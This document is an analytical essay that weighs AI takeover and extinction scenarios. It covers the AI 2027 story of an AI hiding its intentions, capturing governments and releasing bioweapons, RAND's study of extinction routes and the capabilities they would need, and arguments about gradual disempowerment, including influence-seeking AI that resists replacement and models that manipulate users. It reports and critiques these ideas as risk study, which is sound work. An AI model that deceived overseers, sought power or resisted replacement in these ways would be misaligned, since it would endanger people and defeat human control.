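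This matters to the plot because the timing of the killing depends entirely on when construction reaches the places where people live. If construction takes thirty years, Consensus-1 has much less reason to kill anyone in 2030.

The objection about supply chains fits *AI 2027* less well, because Agent-5 takes over existing supply chains with permission and pays people to extend them, rather than duplicating them overnight. The objection about detection also fits less well, since the factories, robots and drones are out in the open and governments and investors are delighted with them. Consensus-1 has to hide only its intentions and the biological weapons. By then it has captured governments and the media, which makes the weapons easier to hide, but doctors and laboratories around the world would still have to miss an infection in billions of people.

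An attacker who has to organise rivals or accomplices faces a coordination problem. AI 2027 removes that problem by putting one system in charge of everything, which is why the treaty is so important to the story. But acting everywhere at once is hard even with full official support. Governments spent about three years vaccinating people against Covid-19, and roughly 70% of the world's population received a dose. Unlike a contagious disease, a chemical spray doesn't spread by itself, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how the spray would reach people indoors or far from any city.

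Other critics doubt that an AI could get this far. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than people in AI safety suggest, although he thinks poorly controlled AI in armed forces is already a large-scale danger. *AI 2027* partly answers this objection, because Agent-5 never fights an army. Instead, generals take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort, because they fear China will do it first. Whether real generals would do the same depends on people and institutions, not just on Agent-5's intelligence.

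"AI 2027" also addresses AI's dependence on humans for chips and electricity, which Pinker thinks gives us some protection. In the scenario, AI still depends on humans in 2028. Agent-5 gets humans to build the robots that will replace them, and its successor kills nobody until the robots can manage alone. This dependence ends by 2030 if robot production can grow fast enough.

### How fast could robots multiply?

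Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their predicted speed of robot-economy growth with several comparisons. The United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks during the Second World War, and they imagine a similar but faster conversion run by superintelligences. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in about that time. Insects often reproduce in weeks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that artificial algae might eventually double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. They settle on a doubling time of about a year for an independent robot economy, and somewhat less while it can still trade with humans.

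They say they basically agree with the account in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which divides the process into three stages. At first AI tells human workers what to do, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things to order. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, directing human labour better could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and robot factories using current physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* adds that an AI that can do every remote job has already mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it should be able to operate a robot.

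The comparison with a car factory is weaker than it looks, because the factory makes cars from parts and steel that other factories have made. To copy itself, it would also need to reproduce the steelworks, the chip plants, the mines and its own machine tools. American aircraft production is a better guide. It rose from about 6,000 military planes in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. That supports a doubling time of a year in a rich country at war that could convert an existing car industry.

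The remaining question is how many doublings the story needs. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, though this varies a lot between types. For humanoid robots, a shortage of one part, the precision gears in the joints, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times the current output, so manufacturers must be making roughly 17,000 a year. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. The time it takes to get there is

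doubling time × log₂(12 million / starting output).

From 17,000 a year this means about 9.5 doublings. Starting from the ceiling of 500,000, it means about 4.6.

| Doubling time | Years needed from 17,000 a year | Years needed from 500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (current average) | 28 | 14 |
| 1 year (wartime aircraft) | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| 6 months | 4.7 | 2.3 |

In AI 2027, the special economic zones appear only in 2028, which leaves about a year. Even if the industry had already reached its present ceiling, production would have to double about every two and a half months.

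Some of this criticism is unfair. AI 2027 never says that the robots are humanoid, and simpler machines are easier to make. The amount of material isn't an obstacle either. A million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would total 70,000 tonnes, under 1% of the weight of the cars the world builds in a month. If a superintelligence could design a joint that doesn't need the scarce gears, or show ordinary car factories how to make those gears, output could jump instead of doubling. But somebody would still have to build and test the machines that make the new part, and Epoch AI expects that output can't rise much above current trends until new factories open.

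George Hotz, a programmer whose company makes a device about as complicated as a phone, thinks the AI 2027 group underestimates physical limits. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) is his reply to a later scenario from the same group. He describes suppliers sending the wrong part, components that fail after twenty minutes and chips that warp in the oven. He also asks whether the group has considered barnacles on its floating data centre. A boat from China takes three weeks regardless of how intelligent the customer is, and a chip takes three months to make.

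A three-month wait limits how often designers can learn from a finished chip, though not how many chips a factory can make, because it can have many batches in progress at once. Between the start of 2028 and the middle of 2030 there is time for about ten rounds of design, if each depends on the one before. A superintelligence might need fewer rounds than human engineers, and simulation would help, but the scenario still requires a great many new machines to work almost the first time.

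Other estimates are longer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra debates a sceptic who thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The figures in *AI 2027* don't reach 100 million by 2030. If output started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, factories would make about 32 million robots by the middle of 2030. Perhaps 32 million could run everything an AI requires, since machines don't need restaurants or schools, but *AI 2027* doesn't show that they could.

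Alexander replies to this kind of objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by distinguishing bottlenecks on AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks on automating the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Anyone who takes both seriously will expect gradual change over decades. *AI 2027* mainly rejects the bottlenecks on research, because better researchers use computing power more efficiently. On this view, superintelligence arrives before most of the robots and then starts building them.

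That makes sense, but we should still assume factories are slow to build until somebody shows otherwise. So Kaveh is probably right that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 in the way this story describes. The title's "probably ever" needs a different argument. A robot industry that takes fifteen years to mature instead of two could still end human control of the world, and Consensus-1 is patient. The extra time helps people only if they notice what is happening and stop it, and in the story they have grown rich and see no reason to.

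### Checking the early predictions

*AI 2027* says it aims to be concrete so that people can later check who was right. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, such as coding assistants that work more like employees and personal assistants that hardly anyone uses. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to 75%.

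AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

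In 2026 events caught up with the scenario, which gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for the year. By May Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $47 billion. The scenario also has AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% from early 2026. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

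The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates back and forth. In April 2025 the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI as capable as people, though their median dates (with even odds of earlier or later) were somewhat later. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028, partly because new models had done well on long programming tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again.

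Then METR's report changed their minds much more. In November all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs and employ the best human team in the world. The scenario puts this milestone in August 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

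They admit they were surprised. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. That is a reason to distrust the model, and they say they have not worked out exactly why it was wrong. Still, people who dismissed the scenario in 2025 because they thought AI would not speed up its own development so soon were further off.

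### What this says about 2030

Suppose that in April 2025 someone gave AI 2027's account of AI research a 50% chance of coming true, and thought that if it did, there was a 10% chance that AI would go on to kill everyone. That person would put the chance of both at 5%. If the account of AI research comes true, that estimate rises to 10%. This is a reason to worry more, but the 10% is still the original guess about factories, armies and diseases.

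A good record might justify raising that guess a little, since people who understand one subject better than their critics may understand others better too. But AI 2027 based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends, such as growth in computing power and benchmark scores. It warns that everything after 2026 is much less certain, and that by late 2027 its authors are guessing at the strategy of something more capable than they are, like a weak chess player predicting a strong one's moves.
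Extending the trend in SWE-bench scores cannot show that a chemical spray would reach eight billion people.

The early successes even make one part of the ending harder to believe. If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, robot makers will have had only two years since April 2025 to expand, which is less than one doubling at the current average rate. Forethought expects the robot industry's growth to start after the surge in AI research and to be slower. The sooner software advances, then, the more robot makers will still have to expand by 2030.

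The most useful evidence about the later steps would come from outside the AI laboratories. For those steps to happen, robot output would have to start doubling in months instead of years, new factories would have to open without the usual delays, and armies would have to let AI use weapons without a person approving each attack. Annual production figures and government policies would show much of this well before 2030, regardless of how the models scored on programming tests.

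## The RAND study of how AI could kill every human

In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* appeared, three researchers at the RAND Corporation published a study of the part that scenario hurries through. RAND is an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, wanted to know whether AI could really kill every human being, and he worked through the possible methods with an engineer and a mathematician. They called their report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer also described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

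Work of this kind is rare. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), published three months later, still describes "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from present AI systems to a catastrophe.

### An AI that wants everyone dead

Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that AI could cause extinction, and they tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute it. They assumed that the AI's goal was to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation or billions of deaths as extinction if anyone survived.

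This design avoids the argument about what goals AI will have and focuses mostly on the last three of the six links to extinction, where other accounts offer the least. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Even a scenario with a one-in-three chance of killing everybody would not be conclusive, so it would not refute the hypothesis. The team's findings on each method are more informative than whether the hypothesis held.

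### Counting the survivors

If a disaster kills a fraction *d* of *N* people, then *N* × (1 − *d*) people survive. For a population of eight billion:

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave 800,000 alive. A disease that killed everyone it infected would leave just as many if it never reached one person in ten thousand. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

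What happens to the 800,000 survivors would depend partly on why they survived. If they happened to be immune, there would be about a hundred of them in a city of a million, surrounded by the dead, whereas people on islands the disease never reached would still have their families, boats and gardens. The RAND team warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they accept that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to continue the species.

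Forecasters and subject experts disagree more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether it would happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament to estimate the risk from genetically engineered pandemics, once people are able to cause them. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance of such a pandemic at 0.08% a year, and subject experts put it at 0.58%, about seven times as high. The chance that the pandemic would then lead to extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, comes out at 0.2% for the forecasters and 3.9% for the experts, about twenty times as high.

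### Nuclear war

The team considered three ways AI could lead to a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might break into the weapons' control systems.

The RAND researchers found "no plausible way" for a nuclear war, however it started, to cause extinction under existing constraints, mainly because people are too numerous and too spread out. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads in total. Vermeer writes that exploding them all over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even pessimistic estimates of the famine that would follow, in which more than nine in ten people die, leave hundreds of millions alive.

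The team is more confident in this conclusion than in its others. But it depends on their judgement that a single nuclear winter is "unlikely" to cause extinction, which is weaker than saying it couldn't. It also depends on the size of today's arsenals. There were about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and an AI that already ran an industrial economy might be able to build more weapons.

### Engineered disease

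The team took disease more seriously. An AI would have to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it, spread it around the world, and then kill everyone the disease had missed. Vermeer thinks an AI could probably reach close to 100% lethality by using more than one pathogen, and could spread them quickly. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they realised the disease could end the species, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. By then, the people who kept its power stations and data centres running would be sick or dead.

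The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and added that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They were expressing uncertainty rather than estimating that the risk was low.

The RAND researchers also thought an AI would need either human helpers or robots that can do most physical jobs. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could simply hire people or persuade them to help.

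### 153 beginners in a laboratory

How useful such helpers would be depends partly on how well AI can teach laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

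Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which is not a significant difference. But the people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

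So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also provided the laboratory and the materials, which anyone working in secret would have to find. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models are also old now. In one of the central tasks, assembling DNA, they often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues write that newer models trained specifically for biology make significantly fewer such errors, and that beginners' ability to get useful help from AI will probably change too.

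The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI with money could do, because that AI could hire people who already knew how to do the work.

### Heating the planet

The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

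The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might refute their hypothesis. It is the only one of the three methods that would kill the last survivors without anyone having to find them, because even remote islands share the same atmosphere as everywhere else.

The scenario lacks a convincing role for the AI. The team admitted that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide both its purpose and its effects. Scientists already monitor the atmosphere closely. In 2018 they reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned chemical that destroys the ozone layer, and the following year they traced much of it to eastern China. The releases had been going on for several years by then, so monitoring is slow, but this scenario involves a few hundred million tonnes,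 more than ten thousand times as much. An AI could store the gas before releasing any of it, but it would then have to hide the storage tanks.

### Four capabilities

From the three methods, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
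4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail, so each is a warning sign. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive.

Deception and access to real-world systems were also among the abilities that Axios listed in September 2026 as still needing improvement, but survival without humans was not. That may be the easiest of these abilities to monitor, because outsiders can count robots much more easily than they can check an AI's intentions. Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the team, has since helped to look for other signals. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

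I doubt that every method needs all four capabilities, though. According to The Sociable, the team gave only three minimum requirements for the climate method: large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective itself. If the gases killed everyone, it wouldn't matter whether the computers outlasted us. An AI that used disease would have to survive without maintainers, because something has to pursue the people who escaped.

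Vermeer recommends policies that would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He may be right, but this conclusion doesn't follow from the study. Weighing the benefits against the risk requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of extinction, and the team was sceptical of such estimates and studied whether extinction was feasible instead.

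### What the team ruled out

Either side can easily quote this study, because it did not show whether AI can cause extinction. The team found nuclear war implausible as a method and could not decide about disease. They thought heating the planet would physically work, but could not say how AI would do it. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve, but that "it is not absurd to say it could".

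"Cannot rule out" is a weak phrase. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, uses almost the same words about extinction from any cause. RAND's failure to rule out extinction therefore does little to support a high estimate of the danger.

The team was firmer about intent, concluding that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking" it, and that even then the actor would face significant constraints. That conclusion covers only the three methods they examined. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody means to kill anyone. The RAND study gives no reason to think this could or couldn't happen.

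### Methods nobody thought of, and more than one blow

The Existential Risk Observatory complains that the team tried "to look inside the mind of a superintelligence" and gave no reason why a superintelligence would keep to the study's three methods. This is a real limitation, as it would be for a chimpanzee listing human weapons, but the possibility of an unknown method is not evidence of danger. One reader replied that the Observatory should have started by offering a method the team had missed. People have already imagined some, such as the drones that hunt down survivors in *AI 2027*, and the study would have been stronger if it had analyzed them as it did nuclear war.

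An AI also wouldn't have to stop after one attack. The team accepted this, and pointed out that a disease could be less lethal if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors. If two separate disasters each killed 99.99% of the people alive at the time, eight billion would become 800,000 and then 80, assuming that surviving the first gave no advantage in the second. But people who escaped a pandemic because they lived on a remote island would probably also be a long way from whatever came next. The AI would therefore have to keep working after society had collapsed, and aim its follow-up attack at the people who are hardest to reach.

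### Whether survivors make a difference

Arguing about 800,000 survivors may seem heartless when nearly eight billion people would be dead. The Observatory calls the team's conclusion about nuclear winter "hardly comforting". A reader replied in the comments that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and wasn't trying to comfort anyone about nuclear war. For most practical decisions, the difference between extinction and a lesser catastrophe is unimportant. A government has excellent reasons to pay for disease surveillance whether the disease would kill everyone or one person in ten.

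Some people who warn about extinction don't separate killing everyone from killing almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios to answer the question "But how?", but they count any event that kills "all or almost all" humans. Two of their scenarios would have failed RAND's test. In one, an automated war between states leaves almost everyone dead. In the other, robotics companies fight governments, and most humans die within months.

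Whether it matters that some people would survive depends on why we care about extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction also prevents all the generations that could have followed. Many of the people most worried about AI agree, and this is one of their reasons for putting AI ahead of other disasters. Anyone who relies on that reason can't dismiss the question of whether some people would survive.

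### Control before killing

The Observatory's main objection is that an AI would not begin by trying to kill everyone, because conquerors rarely do. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI controlled the world, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

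This is a stronger objection to the study than the complaint about unknown methods, because control would remove most of the obstacles the team identified. An AI that governed the world would not have to hide its chemical plants. It could wait until robots had replaced the people who maintained it, and search for isolated communities for centuries if necessary. *AI 2027* ends roughly this way, with the AI taking over long before it kills people.

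But the takeover still needs an explanation. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, and the bombing only worked because that army was there. Germany also relied on Dutch officials to run the occupation and lost the country five years later, although an AI that ruled everywhere would have no foreign enemies to drive it out. The AI's motive also needs explaining again. The RAND team could assume one, but the Observatory says only that extinction would follow "if desired", and an AI that nobody could resist would have less reason to kill people than one still fighting them.

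AI control might not begin with a show of force. Moon has since worked with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, on a model of how people could gradually lose their agency to AI through decisions that feel convenient at the time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment when we lose it".

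## Gradual loss of human control without an attack

Some researchers think people could hand over control to AI a little at a time, for sensible reasons, and later find that they can't take it back. This could happen without a secret pathogen or an escape from a laboratory, so most objections to scenarios like *AI 2027* don't apply to it, and critics who ask what weapon AI would use may be looking for the wrong mechanism. But these researchers still have to explain why people wouldn't stop in time, and why losing control would kill them.

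### Getting what you can measure

The usual starting point is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano doubted that a malicious AI would take its makers by surprise. He worried that machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can score the answer.

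As AI improves, Christiano expects this gap to widen. Police forces would reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would correct these problems for a while, until the corrections also became too complicated and they had to leave them to AI. He calls this "going out with a whimper". In this scenario nobody has to die, and humanity even spreads through the stars, but its present values are only one of many influences on what happens there.

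The second half of *What failure looks like* is more violent. Training might produce systems that seek influence, since doing well on tests would help them gain it. They would behave well until a war or a cyberattack caused so many automated systems to fail together that people could not recover. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders, but he doesn't say what happens to people afterwards.

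In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why it might be impossible to go back. If people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a general argument about institutions. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. Voters, strikers and customers influence institutions on purpose, but everyone who works also influences them without trying, because institutions can't run without human labour. The paper says we overlook this second influence because we have never seen a society without it.

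Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. A company that lets AI make decisions could outcompete one that waits for a manager to approve them. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would make people less useful even sooner. In one of the paper's simplified models, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would have little warning.

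Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can now write, spread and read ideas without us. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it online, and these ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The personality did little damage, but it survived partly because models could easily reproduce it.

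States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this worry. Better surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they started.

### A state that stops needing taxpayers

A made-up example shows how automation can change a government's incentives. A state collects 100 in revenue, 80 from taxing wages and 20 from taxing machines. After automation it collects 200, but only 10 comes from wages. Spending 6 on schools and clinics would raise wages by 10%, and spending 6 on power stations would raise the machines' output by 10%.

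| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue from machines | 20 | 190 |
| Net gain from schools and clinics | +2 | −5 |
| Net gain from power stations | −4 | +13 |
| Revenue lost if a strike halves taxed work for a year | 40% | 2.5% |

Before automation, even a government that cared only about money would pay for schools and clinics. They are profitable as long as 0.1 × *W* > 6, where *W* is the revenue from wages. The financial reason to fund them therefore disappears once *W* falls below 60, when people could still be doing much of the work. Later, a strike that would once have brought down the government hardly affects its budget.

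The government has lost one reason to look after people, but it hasn't gained a reason to hurt them. It is twice as rich, and could keep funding the schools and clinics for 3% of its revenue. What it does next depends on whether it has other reasons to look after people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) summarizes their view as the claim that states and companies that don't need people "won't care about them". That is too strong as a general rule, since most rich countries support people who will never be able to work.

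Kulveit and colleagues compare automated states to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Rentier states have turned out very differently. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Qatar's citizens are roughly a tenth of its population, and foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work. The citizens get free health care and pay no income tax, but they can't vote out the emir. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew very rich on oil while much of the population stayed poor. So a government with little need for its citizens' taxes may treat them well or badly, and a lot seems to depend on who held power when the money arrived. But these governments still need people to guard them, and a fully automated one would not.

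### Shifting the burden

The obvious remedy is to tax the machines and give people the money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text in which companies measure its use), argues that governments should do this soon, before they lose the incentive. Acting while voters still have leverage is sensible, but the tax would also make the government depend more on machines for revenue and citizens depend more on the government for income.

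People who had lost their economic power would rely on their political power to make up for it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. But automation would be weakening their political power too. Companies could spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, and people who had grown fond of AI companions might vote against restricting them. Each change would therefore make the others harder to resist.

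The same connections can also let people use their power in one institution to protect another, however. Voters who still have power can protect wages, and people with money can pay for journalism that exposes bad laws. Kulveit and colleagues show that a decline in one institution could spread, but not that it would overcome efforts to stop it.

### Owners, voters and rivals

Tom Davidson (2025) finds the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* unconvincing, though his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* are "very rough" notes from a couple of days of reading and thinking about the paper. He accepts that human wages may disappear, but points out that people own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of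 running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. In Christiano's scenario, investors keep their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have some influence. Defenders of the argument sometimes mention the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he can't spend as he likes. But Parliament's supporters beheaded one of his predecessors and drove another out of the country, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover.

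Davidson expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to keep power while everyone else loses it. For a person with no shares, it may not matter much whether machines or a few hundred billionaires are in charge. But extinction requires the billionaires to die too, and Davidson can't see why they would let that happen if their AI systems told them the truth. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

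It is unclear how truthful the advice will be. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found some in which it undermined users' autonomy, a pattern that Collins says appears to be growing. They don't count following a chatbot's advice as disempowerment unless, for example, the advice distorts the user's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really the user's own. The study is evidence that people sometimes let AI think for them, but unlike citizens of Kulveit's automated state, they can opt out by closing the chat window.

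Other critics rely on law and elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but they fear that politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until voting made little difference.

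Asking AI for advice doesn't by itself give away power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to overrule them, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control is permanent only if none of these gives people a realistic way to regain it. That is a better test than counting how many decisions AI makes. Governments could apply it now, for example by checking whether a tax office could run for a month without its software.

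Competition between AI systems might also protect us by preventing any one of them from taking over, but Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the cause of the problem, because anyone who keeps humans involved falls behind those who don't. Davidson answers that competition doesn't force anybody to give machines property. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits. He also thinks the few leading governments and companies could agree to hold back, since they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who cheats.

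This seems too optimistic about rivals who distrust each other, and Davidson himself describes a scenario where it fails. About twenty companies develop the most advanced AI, hundreds more adapt and market it, and slightly misaligned systems give their users an advantage. People come to believe whatever justifies using them, including that AI deserves to pursue goals of its own. Those who object use less AI and become a shrinking minority. He found this scenario more convincing than he expected.

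### Would people put up with it?

The sociological objection is that people in these scenarios are implausibly passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and better able to organise. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval that changes how AI develops, perhaps before the technology arrives. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

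Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment, and his examples are mixed, since the machine-breakers lost. Future protesters might also face automated police. But his point about countries matters, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control. Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. Such a state can still feed itself, however, unless a stronger one invades, in which case the scenario includes an attack.

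### "But how?"

Losing power and dying are different outcomes, and Critch and Tsimerman try to cover the second. They want the answers to the recurring question "But how?" to be common knowledge, so that governments and companies can act on them. They argue that even if everybody privately finds such a scenario plausible, the first person to mention it may feel ridiculous.

The categories divide the possibilities by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits.

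| Who intends to kill | What happens | What people die of |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work, then politics | Hunger, pollution |
| States | Automated defences respond to each other and escalate | Drone warfare |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments | A company's engineered disease |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds | A coordinated attack |
| AI systems | A social media AI obtains a more powerful AI's code and seizes power | War, then extermination |

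The categories are logically exhaustive because every death is either intended or not. That would be true even if none of the possibilities could happen, so the evidence that they can has to come from the stories.

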